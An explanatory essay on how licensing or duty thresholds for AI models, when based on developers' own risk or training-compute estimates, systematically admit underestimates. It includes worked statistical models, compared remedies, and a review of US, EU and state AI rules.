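# Selection bias when regulators license AI on applicants' own risk or compute estimates

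## How a licence can depend on the applicant's own figures

A licence is a public authority's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Airlines, banks and drug makers all work under licences, and since 2023 legislators have proposed several times to license the developers of the most capable AI models too. The decision to grant a licence often depends on a number, such as an estimate of risk, and the applicant often calculates that number. This produces a selection bias, because a regulator that admits applicants with low figures will tend to admit those whose figures are too low, even if every applicant is honest.

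Suppose that five developers each want to release an AI model, and each model has a true chance of 10 in 10,000 of causing a serious accident in a given year. The developers don't know this figure. Their honest estimates are 6, 8, 10, 11 and 15 in 10,000, which average 10. The regulator has two licences to give and gives them to the developers who reported 6 and 8. It expects the licensed models to have an average risk of 7 in 10,000, but their true average is 10. Since all five models are equally dangerous, those two developers got licences only because they underestimated their risk.

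An applicant's estimate is the figure it calculates and reports about itself. The regulator licenses applicants whose estimates are below the cut-off (a cut-off of 9 would have picked the same two developers). An estimate's shortfall is how far it is below the true value, here 4 and 2 for the two licensed developers. The selection effect is the average shortfall among licensed applicants, here 3, that arises because licensing depended on the estimates.

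These numbers are typical. If each error is equally likely to fall below or above the truth, all five developers overestimate in only one round out of 32. The lowest report is therefore too low in 31 rounds out of 32, and the two lowest are both too low in 26.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The option that looks best on noisy estimates tends to turn out worse than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name, and its examples include oil fields and research projects that a firm ranks by estimated value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints its results for options of equal value with independent, bell-shaped errors. The best-looking of three options is overstated on average by 0.85 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical size of an error), the best of five by 1.16 and the best of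 ten by 1.54. Under the same conditions, the lowest of three, five or ten reported risks is too low by the same average amounts.

The effect is large when applicants are equally dangerous, but it also occurs when they are not. The applicant with the lowest report has a figure no higher than that of the truly safest applicant, and a true risk no lower. Its shortfall, the amount by which its figure understates its true risk, must therefore be at least as large as the safest applicant's. The safest applicant's shortfall averages zero because that applicant was not picked for its report. This is Ben-Haim's proof with the inequalities reversed, and it does not require errors to be normally distributed.

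Real differences in risk between applicants weaken the effect, because a safe applicant can then win on merit. Smith and Winkler's original numbers on this point came from a faulty simulation, but the pattern survives in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Shared errors also weaken the effect. Suppose two applicants are equally dangerous, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the lower report is too low three times in four. If both applicants use the same method and always err together, it is too low half the time, and selection adds no bias. A common method thus removes the selection effect but exposes the regulator to one shared mistake.

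The winner's curse, an older version of the problem from auctions, is the tendency of the winner to be the bidder who most misjudged the value. A reader's comment on Gelman's (2026) blog post *The optimizer's curse* describes the variant closest to licensing, in which the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the cost and will lose money on it. Gelman argues that the curse does not make the choice itself a bad one. A regulator with two licences and five applicants whose risk estimates are equally noisy can do no better than choose the two lowest estimates, and its only mistake would be to take those estimates at face value. That mistake is more serious when the regulator uses a cut-off, which reflects a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. A model with a true risk of 10 should not pass a cut-off of 9, however it ranks against its rivals.

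A model whose true figure is above a fixed cut-off can get a licence only if the applicant's estimate is too low, and large errors are more likely to produce this result than small ones. The cut-off therefore gives applicants with more dangerous models a reason not to measure carefully. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goodness estimate biaser*, makes a similar observation about choosing the best-looking plan from ten with precise estimates and ten with rough ones, where the choice is more likely to be one of the rough ten.

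### Unbiased and calibrated estimates

An estimate can be right on average in two senses, and most confusion about the selection effect comes from conflating them. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero for any given true value. If a model's true risk is 10 and its developer repeated an unbiased analysis many times, the results would average 10. An estimate is calibrated if, among all cases given the same figure, the true values average that figure. If reported risks are calibrated, the models with a reported risk of 6 have true risks that average 6.

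The five developers' estimates are unbiased but badly calibrated, because the models reported at 6 and 15 both have a true risk of 10. A regulator has to infer the true risk from the reported figure, so it needs calibrated estimates. An applicant who proves that its method is unbiased has not shown that its estimates are calibrated.

The usual correction is shrinkage, which means moving a noisy estimate towards the average of comparable cases, and moving it further when it is noisier. Smith and Winkler show that a decision maker who does this before choosing avoids the curse. But the correction requires a probability distribution for the true values, settled before the estimates come in, and Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get it. Earlier oil fields can provide one for a new oil field, but it is harder to say where one would come from for a new kind of AI model.

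### Why the applicant does the estimating

Regulators work from applicants' figures because the applicant holds the data and usually the expertise. A developer knows which chips it ran and for how long, what it trained the model on, and how the model behaved in internal tests. Outsiders learn these things only if the developer discloses them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, illustrates how much a regulator would have to ask for. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to provide code, training data, architectural details and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on request.

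The alternative is an independent estimate, produced by someone the applicant neither chose nor pays. Few proposals require this. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has taken to members of Congress. The bill provides for registered outside evaluators, but developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

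A licence for an AI model can depend on the applicant's estimate of the model's training compute or its risk, and these estimates differ in whether anyone can ever check them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). After the training run, an auditor can recalculate it from chip counts, running times and invoices, and so can discover that a forecast was too low.

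Regulators usually cannot check a risk estimate with such a recount. Suppose that ten models like those in the example run for ten years each. At the true risk of 10 in 10,000 per model per year, the chance of at least one serious accident is about 10%. At the reported risk of 6 in 10,000, it is about 6%. In either case, the ten years will probably pass without a serious accident, which would give the regulator almost no evidence about which figure was right.

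### Honest error, understatement and shopping

Figures can be too low because of honest error combined with selection, but also because of strategic understatement, where an applicant deliberately reports a figure lower than it believes in order to win a licence. If the developer who estimated 15 reports 7 instead, it misleads the regulator and takes the licence that would have gone to the developer who honestly reported 8.

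Estimate shopping, in which the applicant produces several defensible estimates and submits the lowest, lies somewhere between the two. Risk analysis leaves plenty of room for this, because the analyst must decide which accidents to consider, which tests to count and how much credit to give to safeguards. Each estimate may pass inspection on its own. Smith and Winkler's numbers also apply within a single firm, where the lowest of five equally good and independent estimates will be on average 1.16 standard deviations below the truth. Estimates that one team makes from the same data share many of their errors, so the real gain is smaller, but not zero.

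Each source needs a different remedy. A fine can deter a developer that knows its true figure is higher, but not the developer that reported 6 and believed it. A penalty for false statements may not cover an applicant that chose among several estimates either, because a competent analyst could defend the one it submitted. The regulator would instead have to demand every estimate the applicant made, including those it discarded.

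If the true values later become known, the records of rejected applicants help tell the sources of a shortfall apart. Honest, unbiased errors average zero over everyone who applied and produce a shortfall only among those admitted. Strategic understatement and shopping lower the average of the whole pool. A regulator that keeps data only on its licensees cannot make this comparison.

### What happens when people pick the high figures

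The direction of the bias depends on which estimates people select, so the argument so far does not imply that risk estimates in general run low. People who pick out high figures will collect overestimates. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026), makes this case about rankings of threats to human survival. The post simulates a researcher who estimates the probabilities of 100 threats. The true probabilities follow a power law, with very many tiny ones and a few larger ones, and the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. In the median run, the estimate for the top-ranked threat is about 60,000 times too high. With ten threats instead of 100, the factor is around 1,000.

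titotal hedges this heavily. The author claims no expertise in the subject and notes that nobody has peer-reviewed the work. There is no easy way to validate the model, because human extinction has never happened. The power law is the assumption that the author thinks most likely to be wrong, leaving out correlated errors probably exaggerates the result, and some combinations of inputs make the effect disappear. The real factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower.

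Critics in the comments go further. dan.pandori argues that the model's whole result comes from its inputs, because the errors are too wide and the true risks too close together. titotal reran the model with narrower errors and more widely spread risks and still found a median overestimate of more than 100 times. Jack_S objects that the model excludes probable threats by assumption and allows no learning from evidence. Jack_S adds that several people identified the danger from AI independently, often well before anyone ranked it.

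The critics seem to be right about the size of the effect, and the factor of 60,000 is best taken as an illustration. The direction of the effect is harder to dispute, at least for figures that drew attention because they were high. titotal concedes that the curse would not affect an estimate of a single threat chosen at random, but doubts that anyone came to AI that way.

A licensing regulator receives risk estimates from the low end of the range. Suppose a hundred analysts estimate the risk of one model, newspapers quote the highest estimate, and the developer files the lowest with the regulator. The newspapers' figure is probably too high and the developer's too low. Proving that the newspapers' figure is too high would not show that the developer's is high enough.

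### Licences and duty thresholds in AI law

A licence requires the authority's agreement before anyone may act. A duty threshold lets anyone act, but those whose figure exceeds it take on further duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents. Both reward a low figure, so the selection effect arises in both, but the consequences of an error differ. A developer that wrongly falls below a duty threshold escapes the duties and may also go unnoticed, since it may never have to file a figure.

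Western AI laws mostly impose duties rather than require licences. The EU AI Act imposes extra obligations for models above a training-compute threshold but does not require a licence for them. Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws* described the two states' measures, then still bills, as requirements to adopt safety protocols. By September 2026, California, New York and Illinois had safety laws for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. China is closer to licensing because providers of many public generative AI services must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch.

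The United States imposed a true licence requirement for a few weeks in 2026, through export law. On June 12 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as The Straits Times reported in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the requirement less than three weeks later, after the company agreed to look for and address security risks and to work with the government on future releases, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). The episode began with a report of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces to a researcher at Amazon. In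 these accounts, the requirement did not depend on an estimate by Anthropic or on a cut-off, so the selection effect could not arise.

Proposals for licensing by Congress go back further. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Neither proposal became law. The senators' 2025 bill would require models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to undergo federal testing before deployment, so a compute figure would determine which models need testing.

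Two bills from late 2026 would require licences. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require government authorisation to develop certain advanced models and approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described the MONITOR Act as a proposal in early December, and CNA noted that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October.

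Other pending bills resemble licensing schemes but would not license AI developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, but only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This threshold determines which systems the duty covers, and it measures compute by its cost. Anthropic's draft would let a judge halt a model at the Commerce Department's request, so release would be lawful until somebody objected. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would license the organisations that verify developers' safety work, and the government could revoke those licences if a verifier's work proved inadequate, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that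 supports the bill.

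## A licensing round worked through in numbers

In the round of five developers, every model was equally dangerous and the regulator had two licences to give. In most licensing regimes, some applicants are safer than others and everyone with a low enough estimate gets a licence, but the bias remains. Marks (2013) argues in *The Satisficer's Curse* that the bias does not require competition and arises whenever someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate passes a threshold. He considers this the most general form of the problem, with the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse as special cases.

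### The model

Estimates of risk tend to differ by factors (twice, ten times) more than by fixed amounts, so this example uses the base-10 logarithm of the risk, on which one unit is a factor of ten. Suppose that the applicants' true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation T. Each report is the true value plus an honest error. The errors are also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation S, and are unrelated to the true values. The regulator grants a licence if the report is at or below the cut-off t.

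Applicants' reports differ because their models differ and because their errors differ. Together, these differences give the reports a spread of s = √(T² + S²). The cut-off is a = (t − m)/s spreads above the average report, so a is negative when the cut-off is below average.

The share of applicants who get a licence is Φ(a), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a. The height of that curve at a is φ(a). The part of the curve to the left of a has a mean that is φ(a)/Φ(a) below the mean of the whole curve, so the licensees' reports average s × φ(a)/Φ(a) below m.

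Some of that distance is real safety and the rest is luck. Errors contribute S² of the reports' total variance of s². On average, then, a fraction S²/s² of a report's distance from m is error. Multiplying the two expressions gives the selection effect:

mean shortfall among licensees = (S²/s) × φ(a)/Φ(a)

In this example, the typical applicant has a true risk of 10 in 10,000 per year, and the spreads T and S are both set to 1 for illustration. About two-thirds of the models then have a true risk within a factor of ten of the typical one, and about two-thirds of the reports are within a factor of ten of the truth. With a cut-off of 10 in 10,000, half of the applicants pass, a is 0 and φ(a)/Φ(a) is 0.80. Since s is 1.41, the mean shortfall is 0.56, which is a factor of 3.7. With a stricter cut-off that 16% of applicants pass, a is −1, the mean shortfall is 1.08 and the factor is 12.

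| Risks per 10,000 per year | Lower half licensed | Lowest 16% licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 10 | 0.39 |
| Typical report among licensees | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Typical true risk among licensees | 2.73 | 0.83 |
| True risk divided by reported risk | 3.7 | 12 |
| Licensees whose true risk exceeds the cut-off | 25% | 67% |

("Typical" means an average on the log scale, converted back into a risk.)

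The stricter cut-off lowers the licensed models' typical true risk by about two-thirds, but it lowers their typical reported risk by more than nine-tenths. When T and S are equal, half of a low report's distance from the average is error, so requiring lower reports increases real safety and error equally. The gap between reported and true risk therefore widens, and two-thirds of the licensees do not actually meet the standard.

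For a regulator that cares about the number of accidents, the typical figures also make the result look better than it is, because a few very dangerous licensees contribute most of the risk. The ordinary average of the true risks in the "lower half" column is about 15 in 10,000, which exceeds the cut-off even though every licensee reported a figure at or below it. This average depends heavily on the upper tail of the assumed bell curve, where a regulator would have the least data.

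More precise estimates reduce the bias more than proportionately because the formula contains the square of S. If S were 0.1, so that two-thirds of the reports were within about 25% of the truth, the licensees in the lower half would typically be less than 2% more dangerous than they reported. The selection effect is therefore a serious problem mainly for quantities that applicants can only estimate roughly.

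The closest published analogue to this model comes from medical statistics, where journals prefer results that pass a threshold of statistical significance. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, Van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove that, for any given true effect, published estimates exaggerate its size more when the error is larger or the threshold is stricter. They also show that when the true effect is small compared with the error, the usual 95% confidence interval around a significant result contains the truth less than 95% of the time. Similarly, among applicants in the licensing model that report a thousandth of the typical risk, honestly calculated 95% intervals contain the true value only 74% of the time.

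The same logic applies when applicants compete for a fixed number of licences, and the size of the effect again depends on how far apart the applicants really are. *The optimizer's curse* considered three options whose true values were one unit apart and whose estimates had errors with a spread of one. It put the expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, at 0.22. Smith and Winkler corrected this figure to 0.54 in 2007. For options two units apart, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.21.

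The corrected figures show that real differences between applicants offer less protection in licensing than the original paper suggested. Suppose that three developers' models differ in risk by a factor of ten from one to the next, and that S is 1. The safest model wins 73% of the time, but the winning report is too low by an average of 0.54 units, a factor of 3.5. Even the safest applicant is more likely to win in rounds where its own report happens to be too low.

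### Rough estimates and repeated estimates

A fixed cut-off can give rough measurement a large advantage. A developer whose true risk is ten times the cut-off has a 2% chance of a licence if its errors have a spread of 0.5, and a 25% chance if the spread is 1.5. A developer whose true risk is a tenth of the cut-off has the opposite incentive, because the same increase in spread lowers its chance from 98% to 75%. A developer therefore needs only a vague idea of which side of the cut-off it is on to know whether careful measurement would help it. However rough its measurement, a developer above the cut-off always has less than a 50% chance of a licence, as long as its errors are honest and symmetrical.

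Selecting on reported risk can also favour applicants who measure it less precisely. Suppose that half of the applicants have measurement errors with a spread of 0.5 and half have errors with a spread of 1.5, that the two groups are equally dangerous, and that the regulator sets the cut-off at a tenth of the typical risk. The less precise group then gets 61% of the licences. The true risk of its licensees is typically 30 times what they reported, compared with about twice for licensees in the more precise group.

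Estimate shopping makes the submitted estimates too low even before the regulator selects anyone. When S is 1, the lowest of three independent estimates is typically too low by a factor of 7 (0.85 S), and the lowest of ten by a factor of 35 (1.54 S). A developer whose true risk is ten times the cut-off has a 16% chance of getting a licence with one estimate, 40% with three and 82% with ten.

If shared assumptions account for half of the error variance, the gain from three estimates falls from 0.85 S to 0.60 S. When S is 1, that is still a factor of 4.

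Shopping and selection then combine. In the worked case with a cut-off of 10 in 10,000, suppose that every applicant submits the lowest of three independent estimates. The share that gets a licence rises from a half to three-quarters, and the mean shortfall among licensees rises from 0.56 to 1.03, which makes their true risk 11 times the reported one. (These shortfalls happen to equal Smith and Winkler's expected disappointment for choosing among two and among four equally good options. With T and S equal and the cut-off at the average, the mathematics is the same.)

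In the extreme case, an applicant keeps producing estimates until one passes. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, describes a distinction by the statistician Daniel Yekutieli that applies here. A passing estimate is evidence about the applicant's true value if each draw brings a new applicant with a new estimate, but not if the same applicant produces new estimates until one passes. In the second case, everyone who keeps trying eventually gets a licence, so the licensees are as dangerous on average as the pool they came from.

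A rule that requires applicants to submit every estimate would stop this and also give the regulator a more precise figure, because the average of three independent estimates is more precise than any one of them. If the regulator in the worked case received all three and applied its cut-off to their average, the licensees' true risk would typically be 1.7 times the figure it relied on instead of 11 times, even though the applicants had done the same analysis.

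### The remedies compared

The table below compares remedies for the same applicants under the model, with T and S still at 1 and the cut-off still at 10 in 10,000.

| Procedure | Share licensed | Typical figure relied on (per 10,000) | Typical true risk (per 10,000) | True risk divided by figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator takes reports at face value | 50% | 0.74 | 2.73 | 3.7 |
| Regulator shrinks reports | 50% | 2.73 | 2.73 | 1 |
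| Regulator averages each report with an independent estimate | 50% | 1.05 | 2.23 | 2.1 |
| Regulator obtains a fresh estimate after licensing | 50% | 2.73 | 2.73 | 1 |
| Regulator withdraws licences when the fresh estimate exceeds the cut-off | 33% | 0.54 | 1.42 | 2.6 |

Shrinkage replaces each report r with a corrected figure, m + T²/(T² + S²) × (r − m). When T and S are equal, the corrected figure is halfway between the report and the average. In the table, shrinkage removes the whole gap between the figure and the true risk. It doesn't change who gets a licence, because a report at the average stays where it is.

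With any other cut-off, shrinkage also changes how many applicants pass. If the cut-off is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the average, an applicant must report 0.1 in 10,000 or less to pass after correction, and the share that passes falls from 24% to 8%. If the cut-off is 100 in 10,000, an applicant can pass with a report of up to 1,000 in 10,000, and the share rises from 76% to 92%. A regulator that regards the average applicant as acceptable therefore becomes more lenient when it corrects reports properly.

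Shrinkage changes the ranking of applicants only when their errors differ in size. *SAGE* (2026), which corrects the measured gains from a series of improved AI prompts, explains that a precise measurement keeps nearly all of its observed value, while a very noisy one moves almost all the way to the overall average. Suppose one developer reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 with an error spread of 0.5, and another reports 0.3 in 10,000 with a spread of 1.5. Their corrected risks are 1.6 and 3.4 in 10,000, so the developer that reported the higher risk has the lower corrected risk.

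A reader's comment on the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the point with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of the number of coins inside. One box has a reliable label of 50, and the other nine have very unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. The commenter generated the labels honestly, and each of those nine boxes held 45 coins.

If the regulator knows the size of each applicant's errors, shrinkage can also remove most of the advantage of rough measurement. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, a developer whose true risk is ten times the cut-off had a 2% chance of getting a licence with precise measurement and a 25% chance with rough measurement. After shrinkage, its chances are 0.6% and 1.5%. This works only because the average applicant fails that cut-off. If the average applicant would pass, a developer that measures nothing useful gets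 a corrected figure close to the average and passes too. When the cut-off is strict, applicants also have a reason to claim more precision than they have, so the regulator cannot take their word for the size of their errors.

How much correcting the figures improves decisions depends on what the regulator wants them for. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about choosing between treatments in experiments, shows that the best correction for estimating the value of the chosen option can differ from the best one for making the choice. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Compound Selection Decisions* that good estimates need not lead to good selections. Selecting on the corrected figures is optimal if the decision maker assumes the right distribution of true values, but the correction can make the selection worse if that distribution is wrong.

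When the regulator averages each report with an equally noisy independent estimate, the variance of the error halves and the factor falls from 3.7 to 2.1. The licensed models are also a little under a fifth safer. Some bias remains because the regulator still selects on the average, which contains some error. The regulator could remove this bias by shrinking the average as well.

A fresh estimate made after selection is free of the effect because its error played no part in deciding who got a licence, so that error still averages zero among licensees. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves this and notes that someone with two estimates has to choose with one and evaluate with the other, so whichever task gets the less precise estimate will suffer. According to *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis*, geneticists use the same idea when they identify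 promising gene variants in one part of a sample and estimate the variants' effects in the rest.

Selection bias returns if the regulator acts on the fresh estimates. If it withdraws a licence whenever the fresh estimate exceeds the cut-off, a third of the licensees lose theirs and the remaining models are considerably safer. But the remaining models' fresh estimates are now typically too low by a factor of 2.6, because models kept their licences only if those estimates were low enough. To know how dangerous these models are, the regulator would need to obtain another estimate or apply shrinkage.

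### Why calibrated reports remove the effect

Shrinkage works because it turns unbiased reports into calibrated ones, and the proof that calibration is enough is short. Call the calibrated figure c. Among all applicants with the same c, the true values average c by definition, so the shortfalls average zero. A cut-off on c admits either all the applicants with a given figure or none of them. The licensees therefore consist of complete groups, each with an average shortfall of zero, and their overall average must also be zero. If θ is the true value and E stands for the average, this reads:

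E[θ − c | licence] = E[ E[θ − c | c] | licence ] = 0

The proof holds for any cut-off and does not require bell curves. If the regulator instead gives a fixed number of licences to the applicants with the lowest figures, each applicant's figure has to be calibrated given everyone's reports, because the others' reports now affect who gets a licence.

Calibration introduces a different bias. In the worked case, a developer whose true risk is a hundredth of the average will typically get a corrected figure of a tenth of the average. It could fairly complain that the method makes safe models look dangerous. Van Zwet and Cator show that removing the bias for a given report creates one for a given true value, and vice versa. The regulator should accept that the complaint is accurate but still correct the figures, because it has only the reports to go on.

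The harder objections concern the proof's premises. To calibrate reports, the regulator must know which population the applicants come from. Suppose it uses the average of earlier models, but a new kind of model is ten times as dangerous. If T and S are equal, half of that one-unit error remains in every corrected figure, so each is too low by a factor of 3.2. With noisier reports, more of the error would remain, because the correction gives more weight to the assumed average. A regulator can also misjudge how much applicants vary. If it believes T is 2 when it is 1, it corrects too little, and the licensees in the worked case are still typically 2.2 times as dangerous as their corrected figures imply. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that overestimating the variation is the more natural mistake, because people who are unsure about a population tend to assume a wide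 range.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, shows how much depends on this premise. The statistician Philip Dawid had pointed out that Bayesian analysis, which combines data with a prior distribution for the true values, gives the same answer for an option whether it was chosen in advance or because it had the highest reading. Senn simulated groups of ten drugs, taking a random drug from some groups and the drug with the highest reading from others. In theory, the true effect should be 0.2 units higher for each extra unit in the reading, however the drug was chosen. In the simulation, it was 0.19 units higher for the random drugs and 0.20 for the top ones.

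The result holds because Senn had assumed that the population of drugs was fully known, which made the other nine readings irrelevant. He then supposed that the ten drugs belonged to a chemical class whose own average was uncertain. The two groups no longer gave the same answer, because the other readings now carried information about the class. In one of his examples, the highest reading is 3 and the others average 1. If the population is known, the corrected value is 2. If the class contains 100 drugs that are all equally effective, his formula gives a corrected value of about 1. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) reports that later studies also trace the apparent immunity to selection to a prior that treats the cases as independent.

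AI developers look more like Senn's chemical class than like draws from a known population, since they use similar methods and a new generation of models may be more dangerous as a whole. A regulator should therefore use all the reports when estimating the average. One statistical method for this, Tweedie's formula, calculates the correction from the shape of the distribution of all the reports, without a prior for the true values. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes its use in genetics, where a study yields enough estimates to plot the distribution accurately. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that a related method reduced the bias in experiments that Meta had selected for launch, although Meta was evaluating its own method.

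A licensing regulator would have few applicants, and it would have the fewest comparisons for the lowest reports, which most need correcting. It would also need to know how large the errors are. The variation among single reports gives only s, which combines real differences between models with errors. Second estimates for a sample of applicants would separate the two, because independent estimates of the same model differ only because of error. The sample would need to include rejected applicants as well as licensed ones.

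Calibration also depends on applicants not responding to the rule. Suppose that half of the applicants in the worked case subtract one unit from their honest estimates. These applicants then get 60% of the licences, and the licensees' true risk is typically 10 times the reported figure instead of 3.7 times, so a correction that assumes honest reports will be too small. If the regulator adds half a unit to everyone's report to offset the average understatement, it penalises the honest half and gives them a reason to start understating too. Past reports are a poor guide, because a figure that was calibrated when nothing depended on it may stop being calibrated once it is used to award licences. Penalties can change how much applicants understate, as they do in bank regulation, but the regulator would then have to recalibrate the reports under the new penalties.

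Finally, the proof assumes that the regulator decides using only the calibrated figure. For example, of the developers that report a risk of 10 in 10,000, half might have a true risk of 5 in 10,000 and half a true risk of 15. The figure is calibrated because their average true risk is 10. But if the regulator prefers developers that can deploy quickly, and most of those have a true risk of 15, its licensees will be more dangerous on average than reported. The same problem arises if developers with a true risk of 5 are less likely to apply.

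In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) demonstrate a version of this problem with algorithms that assign refugees to cities. They simulated a setting in which no assignment could improve employment over random placement, yet the standard evaluation method reported gains of about 60%. The predictive models behind such evaluations can be accurate and well calibrated on past data, but their remaining errors depend on the characteristics of the person and the city. The algorithm chooses placements by those same characteristics, so errors that cancel out over past placements don't cancel out over the ones it chooses.

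The paper also shows that a second model trained on separate data can make the same systematic errors as the first, so using it to evaluate the choices is not always enough. A regulator's fresh estimate can fail in the same way. The one in the table above was free of the selection effect because its errors were independent of the first estimate's and averaged zero. If an outside evaluator uses the applicant's test suite and overlooks the same kinds of accident, its figure will be too low for the same applicants, and the agreement between the two figures will look like confirmation.

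## Training compute under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a cut-off like the one in the worked example, but a low figure brings an exemption instead of a licence. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The provider, which is the company that puts the model on the EU market, then has extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, whereas a provider with a lower figure doesn't have to notify the Commission.

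Leading developers reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations quickly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster that size performs 10²⁵ operations in about 18 days, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s takes about three days.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. Providers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, since they will already have reserved the chips. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they notify the Commission. If it does not, they track actual and expected compute use throughout the model's development and notify the Commission if the total later crosses the threshold.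 Any further training by the same provider adds to the total, even after release. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A notification must include the compute figure, to two significant digits, and the method used to produce it. The Commission therefore routinely receives only figures above the threshold, which honest errors tend to make too high. Figures below the threshold, which selection tends to make too low, stay with the providers. Without them, the Commission has difficulty telling honest error from understatement.

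Every provider of a general-purpose model must document its training compute and give the documentation to the Commission on request. But the Act exempts many open-source models from this duty unless they pose systemic risk, so a low compute estimate for one of these models also removes the provider's obligation to keep the evidence behind it.

### A run close to the threshold

The guidelines give two formulas for training compute. The first is based on hardware:

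C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the running time in seconds and H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve on average. The second formula is based on the model's architecture:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. Erben and colleagues add that P should include only the active parameters if a model uses only some of them on each token.

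Suppose a provider runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the figure the Commission uses in its example. The total crosses the notification threshold at 39% utilisation, so the provider does not have to notify at 38% (9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP) but must at 42% (1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP).

Language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% utilisation, according to Erben and colleagues. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the training dates, but not the utilisation, could say only that the total was between 5.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

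A provider can measure utilisation once the run is under way, so monitoring should correct errors in an honest forecast. Accounting mistakes are more likely to last. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision. If a provider trains with 8-bit numbers and measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but multiplies by the 16-bit peak, it will report about half the compute it used.

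The architecture formula is also inaccurate because it omits attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens of a text to one another. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 16.2 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴, matching the run at 38%. The same proportional difference would raise this to 1.04 × 10²⁵. The error is small, but it always lowers the figure, so it does not average out across providers as random errors do.

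### The 30% margin

Providers may use any method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 9 × 10²⁴, the true value could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. Any report between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁵ divided by 1.3) and the threshold of 10²⁵ could come from a provider that is over the threshold and has followed the guidelines on accuracy.

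The margin also allows overestimates, so a provider that reports as much as 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP may be below the threshold. That provider still notifies the Commission, which then has its figure and method. The provider may also argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, but the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

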